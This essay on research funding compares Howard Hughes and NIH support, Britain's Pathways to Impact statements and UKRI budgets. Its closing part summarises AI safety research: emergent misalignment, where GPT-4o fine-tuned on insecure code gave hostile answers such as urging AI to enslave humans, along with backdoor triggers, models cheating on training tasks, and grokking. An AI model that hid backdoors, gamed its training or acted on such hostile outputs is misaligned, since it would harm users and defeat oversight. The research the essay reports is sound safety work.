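If reviewers are poor at comparing projects, a funder could choose promising scientists and let them decide what to do. The best-known evidence for this is *Incentives and Creativity*, in which Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with scientists who relied on the NIH. The blog Nintil gives many of the differences between the two kinds of support:

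| | Howard Hughes appointment | NIH project grant (R01) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | CV and a broad summary of about 3,000 words | A specific project, at more than five times that length |
| Length of award | 7 years | About 5 years today, shorter in the past |
| Chance of renewal | Over 80% | From about 30% |
| Time reserved for research | 75% | No requirement |
| Final selection | Interview in person | Committee that never meets the applicant |

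The institute also reviews its investigators leniently at first. In the first review, it mainly checks that they have taken on new projects with uncertain outcomes, and only the second review depends much on performance. This arrangement is close to the contract that best encourages exploration in Manso's model.

The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's record to estimate the probability that the institute would appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment, which removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as one group always having published more.

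The appointees went on to publish 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also took up new topics. The keywords describing their papers were more novel than before and changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The 96% figure refers to the number of highly cited papers, although popular accounts sometimes report it as the increase in a scientist's chance of producing a breakthrough.

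The appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the appointees were taking more risks. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the appointees published 39% more papers overall, so such failures don't seem to have been a larger share of their work. The change of topics is better evidence that they were exploring.

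Nintil's main objection is about selection. Before appointment, the Howard Hughes scientists already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. Weighting can correct for recorded differences, but the institute interviewed its candidates, and interviewers may have noticed ability or ambition that publication records don't show. If they did, some of the 96% difference would have existed without the appointment.

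Money is another difference. Nintil estimates that an appointment is worth about $1 million a year, although it doesn't cover everything and many appointees also apply for NIH grants. Appointees had 1.35 times as much NIH money as the comparison group before appointment, but 0.82 times as much by the end of their careers. So the institute's money partly replaced NIH funding, and it isn't clear how much more funding the appointees had overall.

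It is also unclear whether the model would work on a larger scale, and Azoulay himself has said he doesn't know how far it could expand. The institute supports only about 250 investigators, all of whom had already done outstanding work. Scientists with weaker records might use the same freedom less well. An AI safety funder would face this problem immediately, since many of its applicants are too new to have a record.

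Even if the two groups had been identical at the start, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of an impact statement, because the appointees got more time, security and prestige, an easier first review and a different application form all at once. The NIH form also mostly requires a detailed scientific plan, not a defense of a route to impact. The study is good evidence that a generous package helps excellent scientists explore, but any one part of that package, including the freedom from specifying a project, might account for most of the effect or none of it.

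### What happens to risky projects at renewal

The Howard Hughes study shows only that another funder encourages risk more than the NIH does, not that the NIH punishes it. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) looked for a penalty within the NIH in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* They examined 103,164 funding periods of R01-type grants between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed 45% of them. Since no single number captures scientific risk, they used four measures, all based on the papers from the period before the renewal decision.

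| Measure | What counted as risky | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to that scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that nobody else with funding in the field had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

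The penalty for pivoting is especially relevant to exploratory work. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that it persisted even when the scientist had proposed the change of direction in the original application and the committee had approved it. On most of the measures, the penalty was larger for scientists on their first grant and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

Work that combined topics in ways new to all of biomedicine was more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky work was less likely to be. Work can be novel without being very risky, for example when it applies a fashionable new technique to a familiar problem. These data therefore support the criticism that reviewers dislike risk, but not the criticism that they dislike new ideas. However, a randomised experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in 2016 found lower scores for more novel proposals, so whether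 reviewers dislike new ideas remains unsettled.

Some penalty on risky grants may be sensible, because a project that is going badly should lose its money. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the NIH's penalty is too large. Among renewed grants, companies' patents cited the risky ones more often, as we would expect if committees held risky grants to a higher standard. But this compares averages across all renewed grants, and testing for a higher standard requires comparing the grants that were only just renewed. A few outstanding successes could raise the average for risky grants even if committees treated all grants alike.

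Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim to have shown that risk-taking causes the lower renewal rate. They couldn't see who applied for renewal, so some of the grants that weren't renewed belonged to scientists who moved on without applying. They also left out grants that produced no papers, which include the most complete failures. Renewal is decided after the work is done, so the penalty concerns how committees treat results, and a scientist could face it whether or not the first application asked about impact.

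The evidence on NIH support for new ideas is more mixed. *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020), by the economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (who became director of the NIH in 2025), measured how recent the ideas behind published biomedical papers were. Papers with newer ideas were more likely to have NIH funding, but that funding came only after a delay. Papers built on the very latest ideas had NIH support less often than papers built on ideas at least seven years old, and NIH support for the latest ideas had declined over time.

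The preference for newer ideas was mostly limited to basic science. An earlier version, *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2018), calculated that this preference would have disappeared if the NIH had funded basic and clinical work at the same rate. The Stanford policy brief *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices* (SIEPR) calls these results disheartening. It also cites Li and Agha as evidence that review panels are becoming more risk-averse, which is odd because Li and Agha found that good scores were associated with the most influential papers.

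The results are fairly encouraging for basic research. The NIH, whose mission is health, supported papers based on basic science more readily than papers based on clinical knowledge. But the study looked at published papers, so it can't separate the NIH's preferences from the mix of applications the agency received. Scientists may have stopped proposing their newest ideas. In a survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme, said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them.

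### What it costs to give scientists a direction

Defenders of directed research can cite *The Elasticity of Science*, a 2020 paper by Myers. He found that scientists need a lot of money to change topics even slightly, but concluded that the extra cost of targeting may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted money. Myers studied 453 NIH calls for research on specified subjects from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million. He estimated how far each call was from what potential applicants had already published and how productive the resulting grants were.

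This agrees with the finding by Li, Azoulay and Sampat that commissioned grants led to patents about as often as other grants. Neither result suggests that naming a subject in advance ruins the research. But a call may do well because it attracts strong scientists, who would presumably have done good work elsewhere. In that case, a funder that counts only its own grants will miss what other fields lost.

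Researchers' reluctance to change topics suggests that most applicants would respond to a mild demand for a route to impact by redescribing work they already planned, so the demand would do less harm than critics fear but also have less influence on research than defenders want. To change the research itself, funders would have to use routes to impact to decide who gets money, and those decisions would depend heavily on reviewers' poor forecasts.

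### Rules between the extremes

Funders could protect part of their budget for open research, as a compromise between scoring every proposal on impact and letting scientists work freely for sixteen years, the median length of support at Howard Hughes. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb has proposed protecting about 20%. The NIH's programmes for high-risk research made only 106 awards in 2021, which received 1.8% as much money as the agency's R01-type awards.

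How much a protected share can achieve depends on the funder's budget. A funder with $10 million a year that reserved 20% could make twenty exploratory grants of $100,000. In the earlier worked example, that many grants would probably produce nothing. A small funder might therefore do better to pool its protected share with those of other funders.

Even with a protected share, someone must choose among the exploratory proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and draw lots among them, and they note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. The case for a modified lottery in *Research Funding* likewise rests on how poorly scores predict productivity. That is a good argument that a lottery would lose little, perhaps the 8% of citations calculated above, but it isn't evidence that the winners would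 do better work. A lottery would also save reviewers from ranking proposals they can't tell apart.

A lottery also protects exploratory research only if that research gets into the draw. Requiring applicants to defend a route to impact first excludes researchers with open questions. A threshold based on scientific soundness would keep them eligible.

Judging on merit alone would go further. *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms* proposes that decisions about basic science should depend more on the investigator's record and less on "the nature or relevance of the projects being proposed". It even favors a way to get funding with no evaluation of the project. Li and Agha's results are evidence against dropping project evaluation, since reviewers who read the proposals predicted citations better than track records alone would have, but they aren't evidence against ignoring relevance.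 The same article suggests moving most basic research into a single institute, so that basic proposals with no stated use compete mainly with each other rather than with projects that have dated milestones.

Judging applicants by their track records also favours established researchers. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes how the NIH created an award in 2007 that funded a few researchers with exceptional records and barely obliged them to deliver anything specific, and later redirected it to early-career scientists. That helps newcomers, but reviewers have less information to judge them by.

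The compromise that would change the application form least is to ask for a route to impact but let researchers depart from it. Formal permission doesn't seem to be enough, because in the renewal data even approved changes of direction were associated with a lower chance of renewal. Committees would have to judge whether the change was sensible rather than whether the original plan worked out.

A 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, discussed by Nintil, offers an argument against too much patience. In the model, Arrow's approach of starting many projects and dropping the unpromising ones early produces the most breakthroughs. Nintil objects that the model treats projects as already available, when researchers propose what they think a funder will support and won't propose anything slow if they expect an early cut. Both could be right for different work, since a six-week AI safety experiment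 can show its promise much sooner than a theory that needs three years.

To test impact statements properly, a funder could randomly assign applicants to a form with or without one, and keep the money, grant length and renewal rules the same. Britain's research councils dropped theirs for all applicants at once, which left no comparison group. Given how widely citations vary between NIH grants, a simple comparison of averages would need about 6,000 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in citations. It would need more if mostly the same projects won with either form. The NIH makes over 7,000 R01-type grants a year, so it could run such a trial in about two years. The AI Security Institute funded 60 projects in its first round, which is too few for this kind of trial.

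A smaller funder could still give two panels the same proposals, with the impact section removed from one panel's copies. With a few hundred applications, it could measure whether exploratory projects rank lower when reviewers see the impact section, and by how much. To find out whether those projects deserved to rank lower, it would have to fund some of them anyway and wait for the results.

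## What British researchers did with mandatory impact statements

Britain's research councils didn't run a trial like that, but for about a decade they made nearly every applicant write an impact statement. Their experience is the closest real test of the objection.

The councils introduced the requirement in 2009 and ended it on 1 March 2020, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Applicants wrote two documents. The Impact Summary, of up to 4,000 characters, described who outside academia would benefit and how. The Pathways to Impact plan, of up to two pages, described how the applicants would bring about those benefits, such as by holding workshops for people who might use the results.

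Applicants therefore had to plan activities more than predict outcomes. *Writing a decent Pathways to impact statement* (2020), a grant adviser's guide, compares a research project to a box of fireworks and the plan to a description of how to set them off. *Pathways to Impact* (2016), guidance from the councils' umbrella body, Research Councils UK (RCUK), asked for plans that were specific to the project but flexible. Plans could include talking to the public about the research. Applicants who saw no possible route to impact could use the two pages to explain why, though RCUK expected few applicants to need this exemption.

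This was roughly a demand to sketch a route, on the scale of four demands described at the start. The grant adviser suggested that pure mathematicians claim the exemption, add some public engagement, and mention fields such as cryptography where similar work had proved useful. A mathematician could honestly do all of this without changing the project. But RCUK also advised applicants to draft the Impact Summary very early, so that it "informs the design of your research". Applicants who did so may have changed what they studied as well as how they described it.

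### Whether a weak statement could sink a proposal

RCUK told applicants that research excellence was the primary criterion. In January 2015, RCUK (2015) announced that an acceptable impact statement would become a condition of funding for panels meeting after 1 April. A council wouldn't let a grant start without one. In theory, a panel could choose a project for its science and ask the applicant to rewrite the impact plan, so a bad plan would only delay the grant.

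Advisers warned applicants not to rely on this. The grant adviser thought reviewers might take a weak plan as a sign of a weak proposal, or use it to decide between proposals close to the cutoff. Guidance that the University of Oxford shared in 2019 said a well-written plan could make the difference between funding and rejection. But the grant adviser had also seen the councils fund proposals with rather weak plans.

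The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds astronomy and particle physics, reviewed its system in 2018. *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* (Holliman, 2018) summarises the findings of the review, which Holliman chaired. Researchers were confused about whether they needed a good impact plan to get funding. Assessment was inconsistent, and nobody had made clear what "acceptable" meant, so a plan's influence may have depended on which panel read it.

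UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that replaced RCUK in 2018, later said the statements had provided little benefit in funding decisions, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. This suggests that the statements didn't eliminate many projects, but panels could still have used them to settle close decisions without choosing any better. Suppose a panel funds 20 of 100 proposals and uses impact statements only to choose the last two from five near the cutoff. Impact statements would then determine a tenth of the grants, which would matter if basic projects usually lost those close decisions. None of these accounts includes a count of such decisions.

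### What academics said about their own statements

Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2016) drew on the reflections of 50 academics in Britain and Australia, which both required applicants to project the impact of their work. It found that people whose research had no obvious impact felt pressure to embellish. Their summary for the Research Whisperer blog, *Impact sensationalism*, quotes a British professor who said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies". Another British professor didn't believe such claims but thought they would help to win the money. An Australian professor thought anyone too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with their university.

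Some of the academics didn't regard this as lying. An Australian lecturer described it as using imagination to tell a good story about how the work might fit into a bigger picture. Others objected to the question itself because they thought nobody could predict impact at the start of a project.

Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, responded that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate. He trusted expert reviewers to recognise implausible claims. Byrne had an interest in defending the system, but the study can't show that he was wrong about the numbers, because a sample of fifty academics is enough to establish that exaggeration happened and explain why, but not to estimate what share of statements contained it. Chubb and Watermeyer themselves complained that some headlines had sensationalised their findings.

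British academics could have used the exemption instead of exaggerating, but those who exaggerated may not have trusted a panel to treat an admission of no foreseeable impact fairly. Chubb and Watermeyer found that academics who had assessed grants differed on whether they considered impact a deciding factor. An applicant who didn't know which kind of reviewer to expect had a good reason to write something impressive.

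### What the rule paid for

Supporters of the rule saw it as a way to fund work outside the laboratory. *Celebrating Pathways to Impact* (2018) argued that researchers who planned and costed their impact activities at the outset wouldn't need to apply for a separate impact grant later. It told them not to worry about commitments they might not keep, because the aim was "spotting and nurturing potential, not delivering on promises". This made the form less of a burden, but it also meant applicants risked little by overpromising.

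Some researchers got money for public engagement through their impact plans. A public engagement specialist reports in the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* that about 15% of researchers in the university's science division were asking for such money. The plans also gave researchers a reason to seek advice when staff could help.

In a later article, the University of Oxford specialist describes reading more than a hundred plans from 2019. Almost all promised public engagement, often through school visits, festivals or online material, but few asked for money for it or explained how the activities related to the research. Holliman's review found that STFC applicants were also reluctant to ask for money, because panels gave priority to what they considered genuine research. The review found little sign that anyone checked the plans' progress.

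Defenders also say that the rule changed research culture. Fenby-Hulse, who managed research impact at Teesside University, wrote in 2020 that it had given researchers a strong incentive to think about the wider effects of their work, but he wasn't convinced that it had produced significant benefits that wouldn't have happened otherwise. He cited a 2017 survey by Vitae, an organisation for researchers' careers, in which 35% of early-career researchers had never heard of Pathways to Impact and another 35% had heard of it but didn't know what it was. These figures weaken the claim that the rule changed research culture, though they don't show that applicants were equally uninformed, because many early-career researchers don't lead grant applications.

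The rule's influence is also hard to separate from that of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's periodic assessment of university research. Universities submit case studies describing the benefits of their past research, and the results affect how much public money they receive. In 2020, universities expected impact to count for a quarter of the marks in the next assessment, so they would have encouraged staff to think about impact even if no grant application had mentioned it.

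### How often the forecasts matched the results

Researchers can also use the REF to check applicants' predictions of impact. In *How unpredictable is research impact?*, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023) traced impact case studies back to the grants behind them, matching 2,194 pairs of case studies and grants. For 209 pairs, they compared the impact described in the application with the impact the university later claimed. The two were aligned in 76% of these pairs.

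This is the best British evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee the payoffs of research. But the comparison covers only successes, as the histories of discovery did. It shows how often applicants with successful case studies had anticipated the impact, not how often applicants' forecasts came true. Suppose 1,000 applicants forecast an impact and 100 of them achieve something good enough for a case study. If 76 of those 100 had forecast the right kind of impact, only 7.6% of all the forecasts would have come true.

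Universities also chose which cases to submit. In a 2022 draft, Yaqub and colleagues warned that the REF may be more likely to exclude unpredicted and indirect impacts. A university needs to show a link between its research and the benefit, which is easier when the researchers planned that link from the start. Thomas Brock's work on hot springs, for example, might have made a poor case study before PCR was invented.

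Research Impact Canada's *How unpredictable is research impact?* treats the result as proof that researchers are wrong to call impact unpredictable. It also gives lower figures by field: 61% for arts and humanities, 39% for science and technology facilities, 36% for economic and social research and 27% for the life sciences. These can't be a breakdown of the 76%, since all are lower. They seem to measure whether the application and the case study named the same stakeholders. If so, many applicants foresaw the general kind of benefit but not who would be involved.

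About half of the projects in the sample involved co-production, in which researchers work with the people expected to use the results. A museum that helps design a project, for example, is likely to benefit from it. The 76% figure may therefore be weak evidence about research that nobody outside the university has asked for.

### Which harm the evidence documents

Critics who say the British rule damaged basic research could mean that panels rejected good projects, that researchers changed their projects to suit the form, or that researchers wrote things they didn't believe. The evidence for insincere statements is fairly strong. Some academics have admitted to writing them, and the unfunded promises in the Oxford sample suggest that many applicants didn't take the plans seriously.

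There is much less evidence that projects changed. The LSE Impact Blog's *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?* (2020) reports claims that researchers had begun to favour public engagement, and even research, that was sure to give tangible results. Critics fear this distortion, but the post doesn't show how many projects changed. In Chubb's doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, academics described profound effects on their behaviour and identity. The pressure of competition had damaged their integrity, but a sense of responsibility had also drawn many of them towards work on impact. These changes in behaviour don't necessarily mean that academics changed what they studied.

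The evidence that the rule caused projects to be rejected is even weaker, consisting mostly of advisers' warnings and disagreement among reviewers. The professor who had to "tell you lies" to do basic science was describing a way to keep doing it, so exaggeration may have protected some research from the rule. If so, the rule would mainly have put at risk applicants who refused to exaggerate, rather than basic research as such.

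None of these studies measured whether the share of basic research changed after 2009 or after 2020. Researchers could test this, preferably by classifying the papers that came out of the grants rather than the applications. If some councils made an acceptable statement a condition of funding years before others did, researchers could also compare what each council funded in the meantime. RCUK called its 2015 change a harmonisation, which implies that the councils had previously applied the rule differently.

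### Why the rule ended and what replaced it

UKRI announced the end of the rule in January 2020. Its statement, reposted by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), said "the impact agenda remains vital". Laegran, who led the University of Edinburgh's work on research impact, reported that UKRI wanted a more efficient application process and thought impact had become a core consideration after ten years. The government's explanation was closer to the critics' argument. Science|Business reported that researchers would no longer have to "precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of projects that "often have unpredictable results". RCUK's guidance had never asked for precise forecasts, but many applicants had evidently read it that way.

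Most applicants still had to write about impact. They now did so in the Case for Support, the main scientific part of the application, and the University of Cambridge (2020) warned its staff that they would get no extra pages for it. The councils' guidance differed. According to the University of Bath's *Changes to Pathways to Impact*, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council stopped treating impact as a separate criterion. It told applicants that it didn't expect them to predict impact, and told reviewers not to guess how likely the benefits were. The Natural Environment Research Council asked applicants how they would enable economic and social benefits, but its guidance for reviewers explicitly mentioned only scientific impact.

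STFC strengthened its demand, announcing in guidance for applicants that impact was now a primary assessment criterion on all its grants (STFC, 2021). It also described what a plan would need for each score from 1 to 5. For the top score on sharing knowledge with industry and other users, it suggested detailed examples of applications, a named sector, a structured plan and evidence that outside partners were involved. STFC acknowledged that nobody can predict every impact, and that commercial benefits might take ten years or longer. But it required every proposal to develop some opportunity for impact, and it didn't count benefits to science itself.

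STFC accepted public engagement as a form of impact, so an astronomer could still score well by planning a good programme for schools. This protected basic research from a test of practical use, but it also made part of the score depend on skill at outreach, so two equally good telescope projects could receive different scores because one team had more contacts in schools.

UKRI returned to the question on 10 January 2022, when it began a consultation on the role of impact in grant proposals. Research Professional News reported that the responses would inform a new reference guide for applicants. In *How we make decisions*, a general description of its process, UKRI now tells applicants that experts will assess proposals for excellence and, "where applicable", impact. This wording may not have come from the consultation, but it leaves room for proposals with no practical use in view.

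### How the money was divided in 2026

By then, British scientists worried more about budgets than about forms. In December 2025, UKRI announced that from April 2026 it would divide most of its money by purpose. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* lists three main "buckets": curiosity-driven research, the priorities of government and society, and support for innovative companies, plus a fourth that supports the other three.

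The government gave UKRI £38.6 billion for the four years, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Wonkhe's *The great UKRI budget shake-up* reports that £14.5 billion of this (about 38%) is for curiosity-driven research and £8.3 billion (about 22%) is for government and social priorities. The £14.5 billion includes general grants to English universities as well as money for projects that researchers propose, so individual applicants can compete for only part of it.

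Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) describes curiosity-driven funding as broadly flat, while spending on AI research is due to rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. UKRI's total budget is due to grow from £9.2 billion in 2026–27 to almost £10 billion a year by 2030. If curiosity-driven funding stays the same in cash terms, its share of the budget will fall from about 39% to about 37%, and inflation will reduce what it can buy.

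The change caused the most alarm when the councils stopped accepting some applications. Times Higher Education's *Three UK research councils suspend funding opportunities* (2026) reported on 30 January that the medical, biological and engineering councils had suspended major schemes, and that scientists feared further cuts to curiosity-driven work. Five days later, leaders of the Royal Society of Biology (2026) and its partner organisations wrote to UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, to express "grave concern".

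UKRI gave an administrative reason for pausing some medical and biological schemes while it moved to accepting applications at any time. *Pauses to funding opportunities* says that fixed deadlines cause surges of applications and make it harder to find reviewers. UKRI has since reopened all the paused schemes, some in July 2026. Chapman gave a similar explanation to the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a lobby group, and admitted that UKRI had communicated the changes badly, according to CaSE's *Our latest information on UKRI changes*.

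The administrative explanation is probably incomplete. The Medical Research Council (MRC) said the transition would also let it rethink its approach to projects proposed by researchers, though it promised to keep funding curiosity-driven work. The University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model* reports that the MRC also warned it would make fewer awards from the applications it was already assessing. But the MRC had also paused several schemes for turning discoveries into treatments, so the pause wasn't aimed only at basic research.

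Dividing the budget this way gives researchers with no practical use in mind the same advantage as the protected shares that some reformers recommend. UKRI's strategy for 2026 to 2031 makes discovery and curiosity-driven research one of its three priorities. The size of the protected share now matters more to these researchers than the impact section of an application, and a reviewer who recognises a promising proposal cannot change that size.

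## Unplanned discoveries and unproductive detours in AI safety

The evidence from AI safety comes from a few projects whose researchers have candidly described how the work went, since the field has no decade of compulsory impact statements to study. These projects include two unplanned discoveries, a long effort that a leading team now thinks it measured badly, and the work of a small group that explores first and tests afterwards.

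### Insecure code and hostile answers

In late 2024 Jan Betley and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models a little further on new examples, and then asked the models about the resulting behaviour. They were mainly interested in detecting backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a hidden trigger, such as a particular word, appears in a request. If models could report their own backdoors, developers would have an easy way to look for them.

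The team had submitted a good paper by a conference deadline of 1 October, but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. One, from a backlog of failures, was to train OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and then see whether it could report doing so. While trying out the trained model, Betley asked how well it was aligned with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a co-author, suggested checking whether it was really misaligned by asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a plainly hostile answer. Betley, Tan and colleagues call this "a coincidental discovery" in their slides for a 2025 conference talk on *Emergent Misalignment*.

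Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) named the effect emergent misalignment and describe it in full in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

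Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- **Secure code.** The researchers trained a model in much the same way on code without the flaws.
- **Requested flaws.** They used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- **Jailbreak training.** They trained a model to comply with harmful requests.

None of these models became misaligned in a similar way, so the flawed code wasn't enough by itself to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suspect the cause is the intent the code implies, since an assistant that slips flaws into code for an unsuspecting user looks malicious. The researchers chose the test questions and used another AI model to grade the answers, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

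### How lucky the team was

Betley thinks the team was very lucky. They could have published without the extra experiments, or finished them sooner. The insecure-code test had such low priority that Betley spent the first month after the deadline on other things, and could have given up on it after the earlier failure. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak. Betley doesn't know why the question about human values came up in an experiment about code, and Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested a further check. Even the published version of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

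Six such steps at even odds would give the discovery less than a 2% chance, but that leaves out other ways to reach it. Betley mentions, for example, that someone else on the team might have asked similar questions. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, so somebody would probably have run into it before long. Luck may have determined who found it and when, as it did with the cosmic microwave background.

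The original project had a safety purpose, so it would have passed a weak impact test. Betley could have named backdoors as the problem and described the route to impact in a sentence. Open Philanthropy supported Betley and Owain Evans, who supervised the work, though Betley and colleagues don't describe what the grant application promised. In Yaqub's terms, the discovery was Walpolian serendipity, because the team was working on one problem and found another.

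The last three months of work would have been at risk if a funder had strictly enforced a demand for a route to impact after making the award. The team already had a publishable paper on its stated subject, and a rerun of a failed, low-priority experiment is easy to cut from a schedule.

The safety purpose may even have helped with the discovery. Someone fine-tuning a coding assistant for a software company would have had less reason to ask it about human values, and might have ignored the answer. Similarly, Alexander Fleming's earlier work on lysozyme prepared him for the discovery of penicillin.

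### What later work did with the finding

Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could easily describe a route to impact for studying it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), which Coefficient Giving funded, argues in its impact statement that the effect gives bad actors an easy way to misalign a model broadly, and that understanding it might help developers teach models safety habits that generalise well.

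Much of this later work concerns "personas", patterns of internal activity that correspond to a type of character. The leading explanation is that a model learns about villains from the text it first trains on, and that narrow training on bad behaviour strengthens the villain pattern everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing such a pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

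That might become a practical safeguard, though not a universal one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that removing the pattern works when the training data are covertly harmful and the persona is a shortcut to learning them, but can backfire when the harm is overt. There is also evidence of the problem outside artificial experiments. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that emergent misalignment arose in production training when models learned to cheat on their tasks.

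So an accidental finding became a busy research topic within eighteen months, compared with the twenty or thirty years TRACES found for older technologies. A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years can't dismiss every unplanned discovery as too slow to matter. It is less clear how much the finding has reduced risk, since researchers have mostly tested the remedies on models that they themselves had misaligned.

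### A training run left on by mistake

An OpenAI team's discovery of grokking was more clearly an accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team was training a small neural network to add numbers on a clock face with 97 positions, where the count starts again after a full circle, just as 11 plus 2 makes 1 on an ordinary clock. The researchers gave the network some pairs of numbers with their answers and tested it on other pairs.

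At first the network memorised its training examples and got unseen sums wrong. Researchers usually stop there, because further training tends to make a network worse on new data. But the person running the experiment went on vacation and forgot to switch it off. By the time the others noticed, the network was getting the unseen sums right, and its accuracy eventually reached 100%. Alethea Power, who led the team, later told an audience that they had got lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful." The team reported the result in January 2022, and "grokking" now means this sudden generalisation long after a network has memorised its training data.

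The team could see that the network had arranged the numbers in a circle, but not how it used them. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, trained a simpler network and worked out its method. It converted each number into waves and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far round the circle each step goes. If 97 steps make a whole number of turns, a sum of 100 lands on the same point as 3, which is the right answer when numbers wrap around at 97, so the network can add without counting past 97.

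Nanda also found that the change was less sudden than it appeared. The network had been building the general method while it still relied on memory, and accuracy jumped only once the general method had taken over. This interests safety researchers because a dangerous ability that seems to appear suddenly might also leave earlier traces inside a model. After noticing a similar pattern in how their models learned, Betley and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment was related to grokking.

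But the practical benefit for safety is still mostly a hope. Researchers have studied grokking mainly in tiny networks. When a team at MIT trained many such networks on this kind of arithmetic, it could identify the method a network used in only about 40% of cases. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, calls such arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks now do.

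The researchers could not honestly have included grokking in a theory of impact for the original project, because they found it by accident. A safety funder would probably, and with good reason, have rejected a proposal to teach a small network clock arithmetic. The world would have lost nothing, because OpenAI paid for the work. Like Richard Nelson's firm with many product lines, OpenAI could afford research whose use it couldn't foresee. The accident cost almost nothing, and requiring a theory of impact wouldn't have prevented it, though a tight limit on computing time might have.

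Nanda's follow-up is a better test. After the discovery, he could have sketched a route from understanding sudden changes to predicting them, but he would have struggled to defend the step from clock arithmetic to large language models. His own team at Google DeepMind would now question that step. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that toy models are so different from leading systems that a study can easily end up describing quirks that don't generalise. The team still sees room for great projects on toy models, but expects a stronger case for their purpose.

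### Months spent on the wrong measure

Nanda's team became stricter partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. At any moment, the activity inside a language model is a long list of numbers, and each number may play a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few "features", each of which a person can hopefully label, such as "French text" or "legal language". In a basic version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

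loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

In this formula, x is the original list, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, and each f is the strength of one feature, which can't be negative. The first part rewards an accurate copy. The rest penalises too much feature activity, and λ sets how heavily.

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It described its two main goals at the time as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The researchers hoped the autoencoders would give a readable version of any activity in a model, which would have made much of interpretability easier. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activity with a given number of features, and they found designs that did better on this measure.

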